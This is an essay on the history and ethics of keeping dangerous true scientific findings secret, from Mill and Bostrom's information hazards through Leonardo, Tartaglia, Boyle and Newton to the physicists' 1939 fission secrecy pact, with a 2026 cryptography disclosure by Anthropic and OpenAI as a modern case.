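# Secrecy of true scientific information before the 2011 information hazard typology

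## What it means to withhold a truth because it is dangerous

Scientists, governments, courts and journal editors have sometimes kept a finding from the public because they believed it was true and feared what others would do with it. On 5 December 2026, for example, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government, but in their joint statement they refused to publish their methods (Anthropic, 2026).

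There would be no reason to hide these findings if they were false. This makes the practice hard to reconcile with the usual defences of free inquiry, most of which assume that people are better off with more truth. In the best-known defence, *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that whoever silences an opinion robs the human race. If the opinion is right, people lose the chance of "exchanging error for truth"; if it is wrong, they lose the livelier grasp of the truth that comes from its collision with error. Mill treats the loss of truth as the harm in both cases, whereas a person who hides a weapon design thinks the public should not have it precisely because it would work.

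Mill's second argument holds up better. Some of his opponents wanted to suppress doctrines as harmful, whether or not they were true. Mill replied that these opponents were still assuming their own infallibility, only now about harm instead of truth, since the harmfulness of an opinion is itself a matter of opinion and needs just as much discussion. The same applies to weapon designs, although an open debate about whether a recipe is dangerous tends to require showing people the recipe, a complication Mill did not have to face. His further claim, that no belief contrary to truth can be really useful, helps less here because someone who has never seen the design is ignorant of it but holds no false belief about it.

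### Bostrom's definition

The usual name for this risk, "information hazard", comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that comes from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". A result that has been kept secret can therefore count, because potential spread is enough. False information does not count, however much damage it does. The risk is also a risk to somebody in particular. When the police learn where a criminal is hiding, the criminal faces an information hazard, though Bostrom would not call it one from everybody else's point of view, since the harm that follows is rightful.

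Bostrom (2009) had already included this definition, and three types of hazard that matter most for science, in a draft circulated under the same title.

A *data hazard* comes from specific details. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. Such details are the most straightforward kind of dangerous information to withhold, because an author can often omit them and publish the rest of a paper.

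An *idea hazard* is a general idea that is dangerous even without details. A well-prepared developer may be able to work out the rest just from the idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb, or that someone could breed bacteria to resist antibiotics. Sometimes a demonstration is enough. Once one country has exploded a nuclear bomb, every other country knows that such a bomb can be built, and keeping the blueprints secret cannot undo that.

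An *attention hazard* can arise even from information that anyone could look up. An attacker has countless ways of doing harm to choose from, and finding the effective ones takes work. Anyone who points to them does part of that work for the attacker. If a country's defence planners talk mostly about viral attack, for example, they may signal to an enemy that viruses are more promising than conventional explosives or chemicals. The better the planners identify their own weak points, the more useful their conclusions become to the enemy. Information can therefore still be dangerous to discuss when it is already public. It is hard to judge how dangerous, since the only gauge Bostrom suggests is the amount of "buzz" around an idea.

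Bostrom catalogued harms that information can cause. He expressly left aside how common or serious they are and how they compare with the benefits of information, and he thought the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it. The catalogue also covers far more than dangerous science. One example is his grandfather, who could not help hinting at the result of a football match that Bostrom's father was saving for later. The term is now common in writing about AI, but calling a finding an information hazard does not by itself give a reason to withhold it.

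### Other reasons for keeping secrets

Most secrecy has had nothing to do with this kind of danger. A discoverer may keep a result secret until it is ready, so that no rival can claim it first. Firms hide processes from competitors for profit, craft guilds kept their techniques among members whose living depended on them, and generals hide their plans.

The philosopher Vincent Müller, who tried to define dangerous information as a separate category before Bostrom did, offers a useful test, which is whether consent makes disclosure acceptable. In *Some Information Is too Dangerous to Be on the Internet*, Müller (2006) observes that with privacy, trade secrets and patents, a particular person has a right over the information, and nobody objects to others having it if that person consents. A method for killing all life on Earth at once may also have an inventor, but the inventor's consent would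 not make publishing it any more acceptable.

Müller argues that if any use of some information would be wrong, spreading it is wrong too. Only a general principle that information should be free could justify spreading it, and that principle is what is in dispute. He admits that he has no argument for a reader who ranks freedom of information above everything that using the information might destroy. His more ordinary examples do not quite fit the argument, because bombs and poisons have rare defensible uses (he mentions poisoning Hitler) and a society needs some people who understand them. He therefore concludes that such knowledge should be confined to a select few. He sides with Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work on the first atomic bombs, against the physicist Edward Teller, who held that ignorance is never preferable to knowledge.

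Military secrecy is harder to separate from other kinds of secrecy. Bostrom's category of "enemy hazard" covers both camouflaging troops and protecting weapons research, and his typology also includes trade secrets, so his definition alone does not distinguish one motive from another. The difference lies partly in how long the information stays dangerous and whom it endangers. A battle plan endangers one side until the battle is over, whereas a weapon design endangers anyone its possessors attack, for as long as the weapon works. A government that classifies such a design may want both to keep an advantage and to prevent a catastrophe, and its citizens will find it hard to tell which motive led to the decision.

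People who censor a truth because they think it is false are easier to distinguish from those who withhold it because it is dangerous. Bostrom's example is a creationist who wants evolution out of the schools. The creationist thinks evolution is an error and would agree that schools should teach what is true. Much of the history of religious censorship is therefore a poor guide to the withholding of dangerous truths, because the censors denied that what they suppressed was true.

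### The parts of a withholding arrangement

People who withhold a dangerous truth have to settle what triggers the secrecy, who decides, exactly what they will withhold, from whom, and for how long, whether or not they write any of this down. They should also have some idea of what will end the secrecy.

Anthropic's decisions in July and December 2026 allow a comparison on the first of these. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, and the company published both. The December weaknesses were in cryptography that the internet relies on, which seems to be why the company withheld them, though its December statement sets no general rule.

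Anyone deciding when to keep information secret also has to ask whether attackers lack that knowledge. Müller points out that scarce equipment and raw materials, more than any lack of information, have kept nuclear weapons from spreading. He thinks a terrorist group would already have used a nuclear weapon if people could download and copy one like cracking software. Secrecy adds little protection when materials are the main obstacle, but a good deal when knowledge is nearly all an attacker needs, as with a flaw in widely used software.

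The decision may fall to a lone discoverer, a group of colleagues (as in the physicists' pact on fission of 1939–1940), an editor, an official or a judge. When scientists or editors agree to hold a finding back without legal compulsion, the practice is *voluntary withholding*. The December case is close to this, since the companies describe "close consultation" with the government on what to disclose and when, and mention no legal order. In any such arrangement, the people best placed to judge the danger are usually those who already know the secret, and outsiders cannot check their judgement without learning it too. This gives force to Mill's complaint about infallible judges. Bostrom, who does not oppose secrecy in general, warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and he quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders whose power comes from their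 access to secrets.

The two companies withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the algorithms. They disclosed that weaknesses exist and said that these do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer schemes designed to withstand quantum computers. In Bostrom's terms, they withheld the data but disclosed the idea, and drew a great deal of attention to it. They probably had little choice if they wanted people to act, since few organisations will replace working encryption without a reason.

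People outside the two companies and one government also knew more than the public did. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai 2026) collected the first reactions. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and could not yet give all the details. British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed. These people are an example of Müller's select few, a group that can quickly become fairly large.

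The companies gave no date for release in their statement. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. The secret will matter less to them after that, but presumably it will still matter to everyone who moves more slowly.

A secret of this kind may end because someone leaks it or its holders release it. It may also end through *rediscovery*, when others independently discover what its first finders are withholding. Two companies separately found weaknesses in deployed cryptography, so there is little reason to hope that nobody else will. According to the statement, American laboratories are also not the only ones doing research.

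Outsiders can also infer a lot from silence or partial disclosure. Bostrom writes that an adversary who notices someone trying to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable and put more effort into it. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. In the December case, Prince told his readers to assume that the problem affected anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography, two very common families of methods. That advice helps defenders, but it also narrows an attacker's search. Hints can do other kinds of harm too. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

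What people infer from suppression can do harm even when there is no dangerous technique to reconstruct. The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks there are legitimate limits on free inquiry, for instance into whether some groups of people are naturally inferior. Yet according to the Carnegie Council's review of his book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, he shies away from a legal ban because it would strengthen the suspicion that somebody is concealing a prejudicial truth.

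### Why delay can be worth having

Keeping a secret can be useful even if it will eventually get out. Suppose that a flaw takes *R* months to repair, and that attackers will learn of it after *T* months if its finders keep quiet. If the finders publish at once, attackers can exploit the flaw for *R* months. If they keep quiet and the repair starts immediately, attackers have only *R* − *T* months, or none if *T* is greater than *R*. For example, if the repair takes twelve months and the secret lasts eight, attackers can exploit the flaw for four months instead of twelve. Anthropic and OpenAI use this kind of reasoning when they write that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

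The calculation depends on conditions that may well not hold. The flaw has to be repaired while it is still secret, and everyone who learns enough to help could leak it. Delay also works only if no attacker already knows about the flaw. If a hostile government found it a year ago, silence leaves the public trusting a system that isn't secure. Delay can't protect what attackers have already taken, either. In an advisory of 2 December, which Tsai quotes, the US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now in order to decrypt it once they can. The new standards come too late for those messages, and delay helps only to the extent that old secrets become less important with time.

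With many weapons there is no repair to wait for, and delay is valuable for the lead it gives. Bostrom imagines a country at the front of military technology that expects each of its discoveries to leak eventually and stays a few steps ahead by making new ones. But he cautions that the rate of leakage may grow with the size of the gap, and that perhaps no country can keep secret more than about one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's level. Faster research would then hurry both sides towards more destructive weapons without lengthening the lead. A country with overwhelming superiority in conventional arms might therefore do badly by rushing to invent a fission bomb long before its enemies could have, and would gain more time by not making the discovery than by making it and keeping it secret.

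## Discoverers who hid dangerous inventions in early modern Europe

In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, several European inventors and natural philosophers wrote that they were withholding discoveries because other people would use them to do harm. No law required their silence. Each discoverer could judge the danger, choose what to hide and later change his mind without anyone's agreement. Nearly everything historians know about these decisions comes from the discoverers or their admirers, who had reasons to make the secrets sound impressive.

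Leonardo da Vinci refused to publish his method of staying under water "by reason of the evil nature of men" (*The Notebooks of Leonardo da Vinci*, ed. Jean Paul Richter, 1880). He expected them to use it to destroy ships from below and drown the crews. According to Museo Galileo's *Water as Microscope of Nature*, the passage comes from the Codex Leicester, notes on water that he compiled largely in Florence between 1504 and 1508, and on the same sheet he studied how fish swim and how a person might float or escape a whirlpool.

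Leonardo was willing to share another diving device, in which the diver breathes through a tube whose mouth is held above the surface by cork or air sacks. He calls this version harmless because of the floating tube. Presumably a lookout could spot the float, so the diver could not reach a ship unseen. Leonardo was therefore withholding one feature, concealment, and leaving the rest of the invention available to anyone with an honest use for it.

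Nobody else could test Leonardo's secret diving method, so it is unclear whether it worked. He did not object to weapons in general. In the 1480s he had drafted a letter offering Ludovico Sforza, the ruler of Milan, bombards, covered war wagons and machines for fighting at sea. He never explains why a hidden diver troubled him more than a bombard. But he wrote his note in a private notebook, where it could not win him a patron, which is some evidence that his scruples were real.

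### What an enemy changes

Nicolò Tartaglia (1500–1557), a mathematics teacher from Brescia, published a much fuller account in the dedication of his *Nova scientia* (1537), the founding work of mathematical ballistics. Valleriani (2013) edited and translated the book in *Metallurgy, Ballistics and Epistemic Instruments*. In 1531 a gunner in Verona asked Tartaglia how to aim a cannon so that it would shoot as far as possible. Tartaglia had never fired a gun, but he worked out from geometry that the barrel should be raised to 45 degrees. The next year two other gunners bet on the same question and tested it with a cannon in the countryside. The one who used Tartaglia's angle shot 1,972 perches, and his rival, who aimed lower, shot 1,872.

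Tartaglia went on to study incendiary mixtures and how range varies with elevation. One day, he writes, it struck him that perfecting an art so destructive of the human species was cruel and deserved God's punishment. He was thinking especially of Christians, who were always at war with one another. He tore up and burned his papers. He still remembered some results against his will, but he refused to teach them to anyone, for friendship or payment, though many asked.

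By December 1537 Tartaglia had changed his mind. The Ottoman Empire was expanding, and he saw it as a "wolf" that wanted to get in among the flock. He no longer thought it right to hide his knowledge, and he regretted having stopped the work.

Within six years, Tartaglia went from treating knowledge of gunnery as a sin to treating it as something like a duty, and the only change was in whom the guns might be used against. He does not answer his earlier argument. Christian princes were still fighting each other and could use his book to do so. He meant to instruct every Christian, but no printer in Venice could stop a copy from reaching the Ottomans. Publishing better gunnery to both sides makes sense only if one's own side gains more from it, and he never asks whether it would.

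He also held back part of the work, printing only three of the five books he had announced. The fourth was to contain range tables, and the fifth was to deal with incendiaries. He offered these only in handwriting or by word of mouth, for "several reasons" that he did not name. He may have thought it safer to publish the general theory and restrict the parts a gunner could use at once. But he also made his living by teaching and consulting, and those were the parts gunners would pay for.

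The rest of the dedication does not help decide between these motives. Tartaglia addressed it to Francesco Maria della Rovere, Duke of Urbino, who commanded the Venetian forces, and compared his book to a small river seeking the sea of the duke's greatness. He was also promoting a new subject. According to the Museum of the History of Science in Oxford, he recast gunnery as a mathematical discipline and proudly announced it as a new science. His claim that he had once burned his work on this science because it was too terrible to teach, for which he is the only source, is unlikely to have lowered readers' opinion of it.

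The work Tartaglia burned may also have posed little danger. Valleriani traces the gunner's quadrant, which measures a cannon's elevation, back to at least 1410, so gunners could already find the best angle by trial, as the two men who made the bet nearly did. The theory behind the angle was Aristotle's, and Tartaglia thought a heavy body could not combine natural and violent motion, although Galileo later explained a projectile's path by combining horizontal motion with a fall. Tartaglia alone judged whether his science was dangerous, and he was not strict about whether it was correct. When the distances from the bet did not fit his calculations, he suspected the measurers, his informant or the loading of the second shot.

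John Napier (1550–1617) was the Scottish landowner who invented logarithms. Molland (2004), in *Napier, John, of Merchiston*, describes a document of 1596 in which Napier listed his inventions for war, at a time when a Spanish attack still seemed possible. They included two burning mirrors for setting fire to ships, a gun that would supposedly destroy everything within a chosen area, and an armoured chariot from which men could fire through small holes. Museo Galileo's *John Napier* adds an underwater craft.

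Napier describes what these weapons would do but says very little about how they would work. This vagueness protects a dangerous secret, but an inventor who wanted backing and feared being copied would also write this way. Napier knew the value of inventions. He patented a screw for draining mines at about the same time, and his family patented a method of manuring land with salt in 1598. At this stage he seems to have wanted the right people to have his weapons, and there is no sign that he wanted to keep them from everyone.

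### Doubtful stories and ordinary secrecy

The story that Napier died without revealing how his gun worked comes from Sir Thomas Urquhart's *The Jewel* (1652), published thirty-five years after Napier's death. According to Urquhart, a friend begged Napier for the secret as he was dying, but Napier refused because people already had too many devices for destroying one another and he would not add to them. Urquhart also claims that Napier had demonstrated the gun on a Scottish plain by killing many cattle and sheep, some of them a mile apart.

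If this were true, it would be a better example of conscience than Tartaglia's, since Napier never relented. But Urquhart is a very poor witness. Molland calls him eccentric and cites no other source for the slaughter of the livestock. According to a biography of Urquhart reproduced by Project Gutenberg, he published a pedigree, also in 1652, that traced his family back to Adam through Noah. He introduced it with a letter praising himself, signed with the initials of an invented well-wisher, and he had used the same trick in a 1645 book on trigonometry. In that book he also wrote that the sages of antiquity would have worshipped Napier as a god. The story of the deathbed refusal may draw on some family memory, but this evidence is too weak to rely on.

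There is even less evidence for a similar story about the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon. In 1904 Henry Hime, a British artillery officer, claimed that Bacon had concealed the recipe for gunpowder in an anagram. Hime had to rearrange the letters rather freely to get the recipe. Critics replied that the anagram is missing from the early manuscripts and that Bacon may not have written the chapter in which it appears. Bacon also mentioned exploding toys openly elsewhere, so it is unclear what the cipher would have protected.

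Such legends are easy to believe because secrecy was common at the time, though mostly for reasons unrelated to danger. Pamela Long, in *Openness, Secrecy, Authorship* (2001), connects craft secrecy with the idea, which grew in medieval towns, that a technique could be somebody's property. She also shows that engineers wrote openly about guns and machines when a prince was likely to reward them. William Eamon, in *Science and the Secrets of Nature* (1994), studies the printed "books of secrets", which collected recipes for medicines, dyes and the like. Their publishers attracted buyers by promising that the contents had once been hidden. An inventor could therefore profit by keeping a secret, revealing it, or letting others know he had one.

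Tartaglia also kept a harmless secret, his solution of cubic equations. Valleriani (2013), in *The Author*, recounts how Tartaglia confided it to the mathematician Girolamo Cardano under an oath of secrecy. Cardano published it anyway in 1545, and Tartaglia denounced him in print the following year. The Swiss instrument maker Jost Bürgi was similarly secretive about logarithms. Molland mentions that Bürgi developed a form of them at roughly the same time as Napier. Even his friend Johannes Kepler learned of the work only later, and Bürgi did not publish it until 1620, six years after Napier published his.

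Alchemists also had a religious reason for secrecy. The Alchemy Website's *Scottish Alchemists* quotes a Napier family instruction to keep an alchemical book in the charter chest and show it only to a close friend who was learned, discreet and God-fearing. The writer says God had appointed such mysteries for a few people, and does not suggest that revealing them would hurt anyone.

Men like these routinely hid harmless things, so secrecy alone is weak evidence that one of them feared what his invention would do. His own statement is stronger evidence if he gained nothing by making it. Leonardo's statement meets that test best. Tartaglia says that he turned down money, which would be more convincing if anyone else had recorded it. He may well have been both sincere and ambitious, and his dedication does not show how much each motive mattered.

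### A college that decides together

Francis Bacon, the English philosopher and former lord chancellor, imagined a group deciding whether to hide inventions. His *New Atlantis*, published in 1627, the year after his death, is an unfinished tale about an island with a great research college called Salomon's House. His chaplain, William Rawley, called the college a model in his preface, which is reprinted in *The works of Francis Bacon, lord chancellor of England*. Rawley admitted that nobody could copy the college in every respect but thought most of it was within human power.

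In the Project Gutenberg text, one of the fathers of the house explains its work to a visitor. The house has thirty-six fellows with fixed duties. Some collect experiments from books, others carry out new ones, and three draw general principles from the results. The fellows test poisons on animals, build cannon stronger than any in Europe, mix new kinds of gunpowder and make fires that burn in water and cannot be put out. They also have boats that travel underwater, an invention that Leonardo would not describe.

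The fellows consult about which discoveries to publish and which to keep secret, and all of them swear an oath to conceal the secret ones. They reveal some of these secrets to the state but not others. They tour the island's main cities, where they announce the discoveries they have chosen to publish.

On paper, this improved on leaving the decision to a lone discoverer. A single fellow could no longer settle the matter out of vanity or panic, and a discovery could be kept within the college, shared with the government or made public. But Bacon gives the fellows no rule for deciding what to conceal, no way of settling disagreements and no date for reviewing old secrets. A fellow who came to think the others wrong would still be bound by his oath.

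Bacon does not mention danger as a reason for concealment. A modern reader infers this motive because the college makes weapons, but Bacon may have had the island's advantage in mind. Twelve of the fellows travel abroad under false nationalities to bring home other countries' books and experiments, while the island hides its own existence. The college also has a statue of the monk who supposedly invented gunpowder in its gallery of honoured inventors, which would be odd if the fellows thought some inventions too harmful to release.

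The boldest part of Bacon's design is that the fellows may keep secrets from the state. He evidently trusted them to judge better than a government when it should know something. The design gives the decision to thirty-six judges instead of one, but nobody can check their judgment. Neither officials nor anyone else on the island can ask whether the fellows were right to hide a discovery if they have never heard of it.

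### Newton, Boyle and the quicksilver that heated gold

Fifty years later the chemist Robert Boyle sought outside opinion before deciding whether to disclose a discovery. In February 1676 he published *Of the Incalescence of Quicksilver with Gold, Generously Imparted by B. R.* under the initials B. R., reporting that a specially prepared mercury grew hot when mixed with powdered gold. The article appeared in *Philosophical Transactions*, which Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society, had founded in 1665. The journal was an early outlet for sharing results, a practice that later became the norm. Oldenburg had mixed the ingredients in his own hand and felt the heat, and the society's president repeated the experiment. Boyle let both men confirm the effect but kept secret how he prepared the mercury.

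Alchemists had long sought a "philosophical mercury" that would turn base metals into gold, and Boyle's looked like a candidate. He asked the "wise and skilful" whether its medical benefits were likely to outweigh the "political inconveniences" if the mercury proved to be of the best kind and fell into the wrong hands. He did not say what these inconveniences were, but cheap gold would have wrecked any currency based on it. He wrote that he was obliged to be silent until he had an answer.

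Besides the danger, Boyle says, one of his chief reasons for hesitating was the prospect of letters asking about the mercury, because his hand was too weak to write replies and he did not want a secretary to handle the subject. But he also wanted to compare notes with other alchemists about the recipe, which he had received in about 1652 from his American mentor George Starkey. Hunter (2015), in *Alchemy in the Transactions*, points out that the journal printed the article in parallel columns of English and Latin so that alchemists on the Continent could read it and respond. Boyle could hardly have invited responses without revealing that he had something worth discussing.

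Isaac Newton discussed Boyle's mercury preparation in a letter to Oldenburg of 26 April 1676, transcribed by the Newton Project. He predicted that many people's fingers would "itch" for the preparation and that some would press for its publication because of the good it might do. Newton himself expected little good from it. He thought the mercury probably carried coarse metallic particles that shook the gold violently, much as acids heat what they dissolve, and he doubted it would be useful in medicine. He still hoped that Boyle would keep "high silence", because the preparation might lead to something nobler. If there was "any verity in the Hermetick writers" (the alchemists), revealing that nobler thing would do immense damage to the world.

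Newton recommended secrecy because he suspected such a danger, but his only reason for suspecting it was that others who knew the preparation had chosen to conceal it. This was a bad inference, because alchemists had many other reasons for concealing things. Some thought the art sacred, and some had nothing to reveal. Boyle had found an alchemical book that seemed to describe a mercury like his in allegory but did not mention that it grew hot when mixed with gold. He could not tell whether such writers had kept quiet about the heating or had never known of it.

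No chemical preparation turns base metal into gold, so the disaster Newton feared could not have happened. Bostrom counts only true information as an information hazard, which rules out the kind Newton imagined. Newton could not know this. He said only that there might be a danger, and he saw little to lose by waiting. His reasoning was reasonable up to a point, since a small chance of an immense loss can outweigh a modest benefit. But it would justify silence about almost anything unless someone could show that the chance was zero.

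Newton proposed that Boyle wait until he had learned the truth from his own experience or from a true Hermetic philosopher, "if there be any such", whose judgement on the point would outweigh everyone else's. He was sending Boyle for advice to people who already believed in the secret, and he asked Oldenburg to keep the letter private, so no sceptic could answer it. Hunter writes that Oldenburg took the hint, and the journal never printed another article of the kind. It is unclear how much useful advice Boyle received from other readers. If no true adept came forward, he had only his own experience, and he had already had the mercury for more than twenty years without finding out whether it was dangerous.

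## The physicists' voluntary secrecy about fission, 1939–1940

The physicists who tried to keep findings about nuclear fission secret in 1939 were right about the danger, unlike Newton, who feared a disaster from Boyle's mercury that could never have happened. Boyle also had to restrain only himself, while the physicists needed the cooperation of laboratories in several countries that were close to discovering the same facts and could publish them.

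Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin that neutrons, the uncharged particles found in nuclei, can split uranium, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained the result. Within weeks Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York who had fled the Nazis, began urging colleagues to withhold whatever they found next. His first attempt failed in April 1939, but a second in 1940 stopped nearly all American publication on fission well over a year before the United States entered the war. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed both attempts from letters and interviews.

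### Why the number of neutrons mattered

Splitting one uranium nucleus releases a tiny amount of energy. A useful amount, or an explosion, requires each fission to set off others, which it can do only if it releases neutrons. Some of those neutrons will escape from the uranium, and other nuclei will absorb some without splitting. If a fission releases *ν* neutrons on average, and a fraction *p* of them split another nucleus, each fission causes an average of *k* = *ν* × *p* further fissions.

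The reaction grows if *k* is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less than 1. With *k* at 1.1, one fission leads to nearly 14,000 in the hundredth generation, whereas with *k* at 0.9, a million fissions dwindle to about 27.

The value of *ν* therefore determined how many neutrons could be lost without stopping a chain reaction. If it was 2, more than half the neutrons had to cause another fission. The group at Columbia University in New York estimated about two in March 1939, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. A month later a group in Paris estimated between three and four. At 3.5, only about 29 per cent of the neutrons would have to cause another fission. The true value is about 2.5, which requires 40 per cent, so the Paris estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Both groups published their estimates in April.

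### Szilard's first attempt

Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he sent F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, a plan under which nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries would show dangerous results only to each other. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind, and they suspected that he wanted the patent for money. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he eventually gave up on the idea himself. He wrote to the Admiralty in December 1938 to withdraw the patent, then heard about fission and cabled five weeks after his letter to reinstate it.

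Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived from Fascist Italy, was the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia. Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a colleague there, to tell Fermi that any work on neutrons from fission should stay secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard went to ask him why, he said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility until someone had shown it to be real, while Szilard thought it meant taking precautions until someone had ruled it out.

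Szilard also worried about Paris, where Frédéric Joliot ran a strong laboratory. He already knew Joliot, who had once offered him the use of a high-voltage machine for an experiment (Joliot 1937). In late January 1939 a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram from Joliot's collaborator Hans Halban saying that Joliot's experiments were secret. Szilard took this to mean that Joliot was already looking for neutrons from fission. He was right, but the telegram was probably about something else, since Joliot did not start on fission until soon after the visitor Halban was writing to had left Paris.

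On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that if uranium released more than one neutron when it split, a chain reaction might be possible, and this might lead to bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". Physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publishing on the subject but had decided nothing. Szilard said he was writing only so that Joliot would understand a cable that might arrive in a few weeks.

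Szilard's first appeal to Joliot for secrecy was weak because it asked for no commitment. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and mentioned that he was working on fission, but said nothing about secrecy. The French heard no more and assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

By then the Columbia physicists knew this too. Szilard had borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons. Fermi's team found them in a separate experiment. Both teams sent papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later, in Washington, Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, argued with Fermi about whether to publish them. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to abide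 by the majority and arranged for the journal to hold the papers.

Then they learned of the French paper, and Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, and that Joliot would have to agree to secrecy if Columbia kept withholding its results while reading his. They left the decision to George Pegram, head of the physics department.

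Szilard's friends made use of Pegram's delay. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled Halban with a fuller version of the 1935 plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would not print them until it was certain that no harm would follow. Meanwhile the physicists would send copies to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark, so that those who kept quiet could still use one another's results.

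The plan won a surprising amount of support in about a week, though the French had not yet agreed. The prominent British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft backed it and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to help. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, joined, and a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to hold back future papers. Even Niels Bohr agreed to go along, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion and that physicists could keep an important result from the military.

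### Joliot's refusal

The French replied around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. They had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press in February about the Carnegie group's work. Szilard cabled back that the group had seen only a few neutrons that emerge some seconds after fission, which were harmless, and that it had since agreed to cooperate. Joliot answered that he had studied the question and thought it best to publish now.

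Joliot's reasons for refusing to join the agreement are still a little uncertain. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth 1945), the US government's official history of the bomb project, usually called the Smyth Report, gives only one. It says he refused "apparently" because the *Physical Review* had printed a letter sent in before all the Americans had joined. Weart, who had access to the recollections of Joliot's team, found several more. Joliot believed in an international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues thought industrial power was closer than a bomb, and they feared losing the money to develop it if others published first. They could also hardly believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group had thought up.

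Joliot gave Szilard his own explanation on 19 April. He wrote that he had been among the first to understand Szilard's reasons, but that others were also working on the problem, and that newspapers and scientific journals had already explained clearly what fission might do. He agreed with a pact in principle, provided it covered every laboratory able to take up the question. He said these were his only reasons.

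Joliot's letter is the earliest of these accounts, which counts in its favour. It partly agrees with Smyth's, since both mention American leaks, though Joliot complains of a general flood of articles and Smyth of one paper. But Joliot was writing to a man he had just turned down. Weart's longer list is probably nearer the truth, because it would have been easier for Joliot to tell the man that the secret was already out than to admit he was afraid of losing credit and funding.

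Within days, Pegram decided in favor of publication. According to Szilard, he did so partly because Rabi had mistakenly concluded that the Columbia results had leaked. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois and found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew about them, but Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy.

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons. The paper helped to start official research in Britain and Germany, which were at war with each other by September. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government and start experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office. The paper may have encouraged Soviet physicists as well.

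Silence might not have prevented those programmes. Joliot's earlier paper had already announced the neutrons, and newspapers were speculating about explosions. The two German letters, sent at about the same time without coordination, suggest that several people in Germany were ready to act on the next hint. In July, Szilard told Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not come up yet, and that it might still be possible to set up "a sort of second line of defense".

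### The arithmetic of a pact

Suppose that six laboratories can each make and publish the same discovery, and that each is 90 per cent likely to withhold it. If they decide independently, the probability that all six withhold it is 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 53 per cent. To raise that probability to 90 per cent, each laboratory would have to be about 98.3 per cent likely to withhold the discovery. Joliot's condition that the pact should cover everyone makes full compliance less likely, since the probability falls to 28 per cent with twelve such laboratories, but a pact that leaves out capable laboratories protects little.

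The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg gave a general account of this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine several people who all want the best outcome and can each bring about some event alone, such as publishing a discovery. Each person estimates, with some error, whether the event would do more good than harm. The event happens as soon as one person thinks it worthwhile, so the most favourable estimate determines the outcome even if it is badly wrong. A larger group is more likely to include someone whose error is large enough to make a harmful event seem worthwhile.

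They recommend that people in this position act alone less often than their own judgement suggests, for example by talking first, deferring to a vote, or treating the others' restraint as evidence. Suppose that publication would be a mistake and that each of the six laboratories has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly favouring it. If each acts alone, somebody publishes 47 per cent of the time. If at least four must support publication, it happens only about once in 800 cases.

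Fermi did roughly what the three philosophers recommend when he gave way to the majority in Washington. Joliot did not, although he knew that the Americans were holding back their results. Misjudging the danger explains only part of his refusal. He also wanted to publish before his rivals, and a better estimate of the danger would not have changed that. The delayed-printing scheme was meant to address this motive by protecting priority, and it might have worked if he had trusted the others to follow it.

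The assumption that laboratories decide independently is also false for 1939, since they were watching each other. Fermi became much less willing to wait once the French had published, and the French doubted that anyone would wait. Weart thinks the French might have found the scheme more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it. The French publication made several laboratories less likely to wait, and such a letter could have had the opposite effect.

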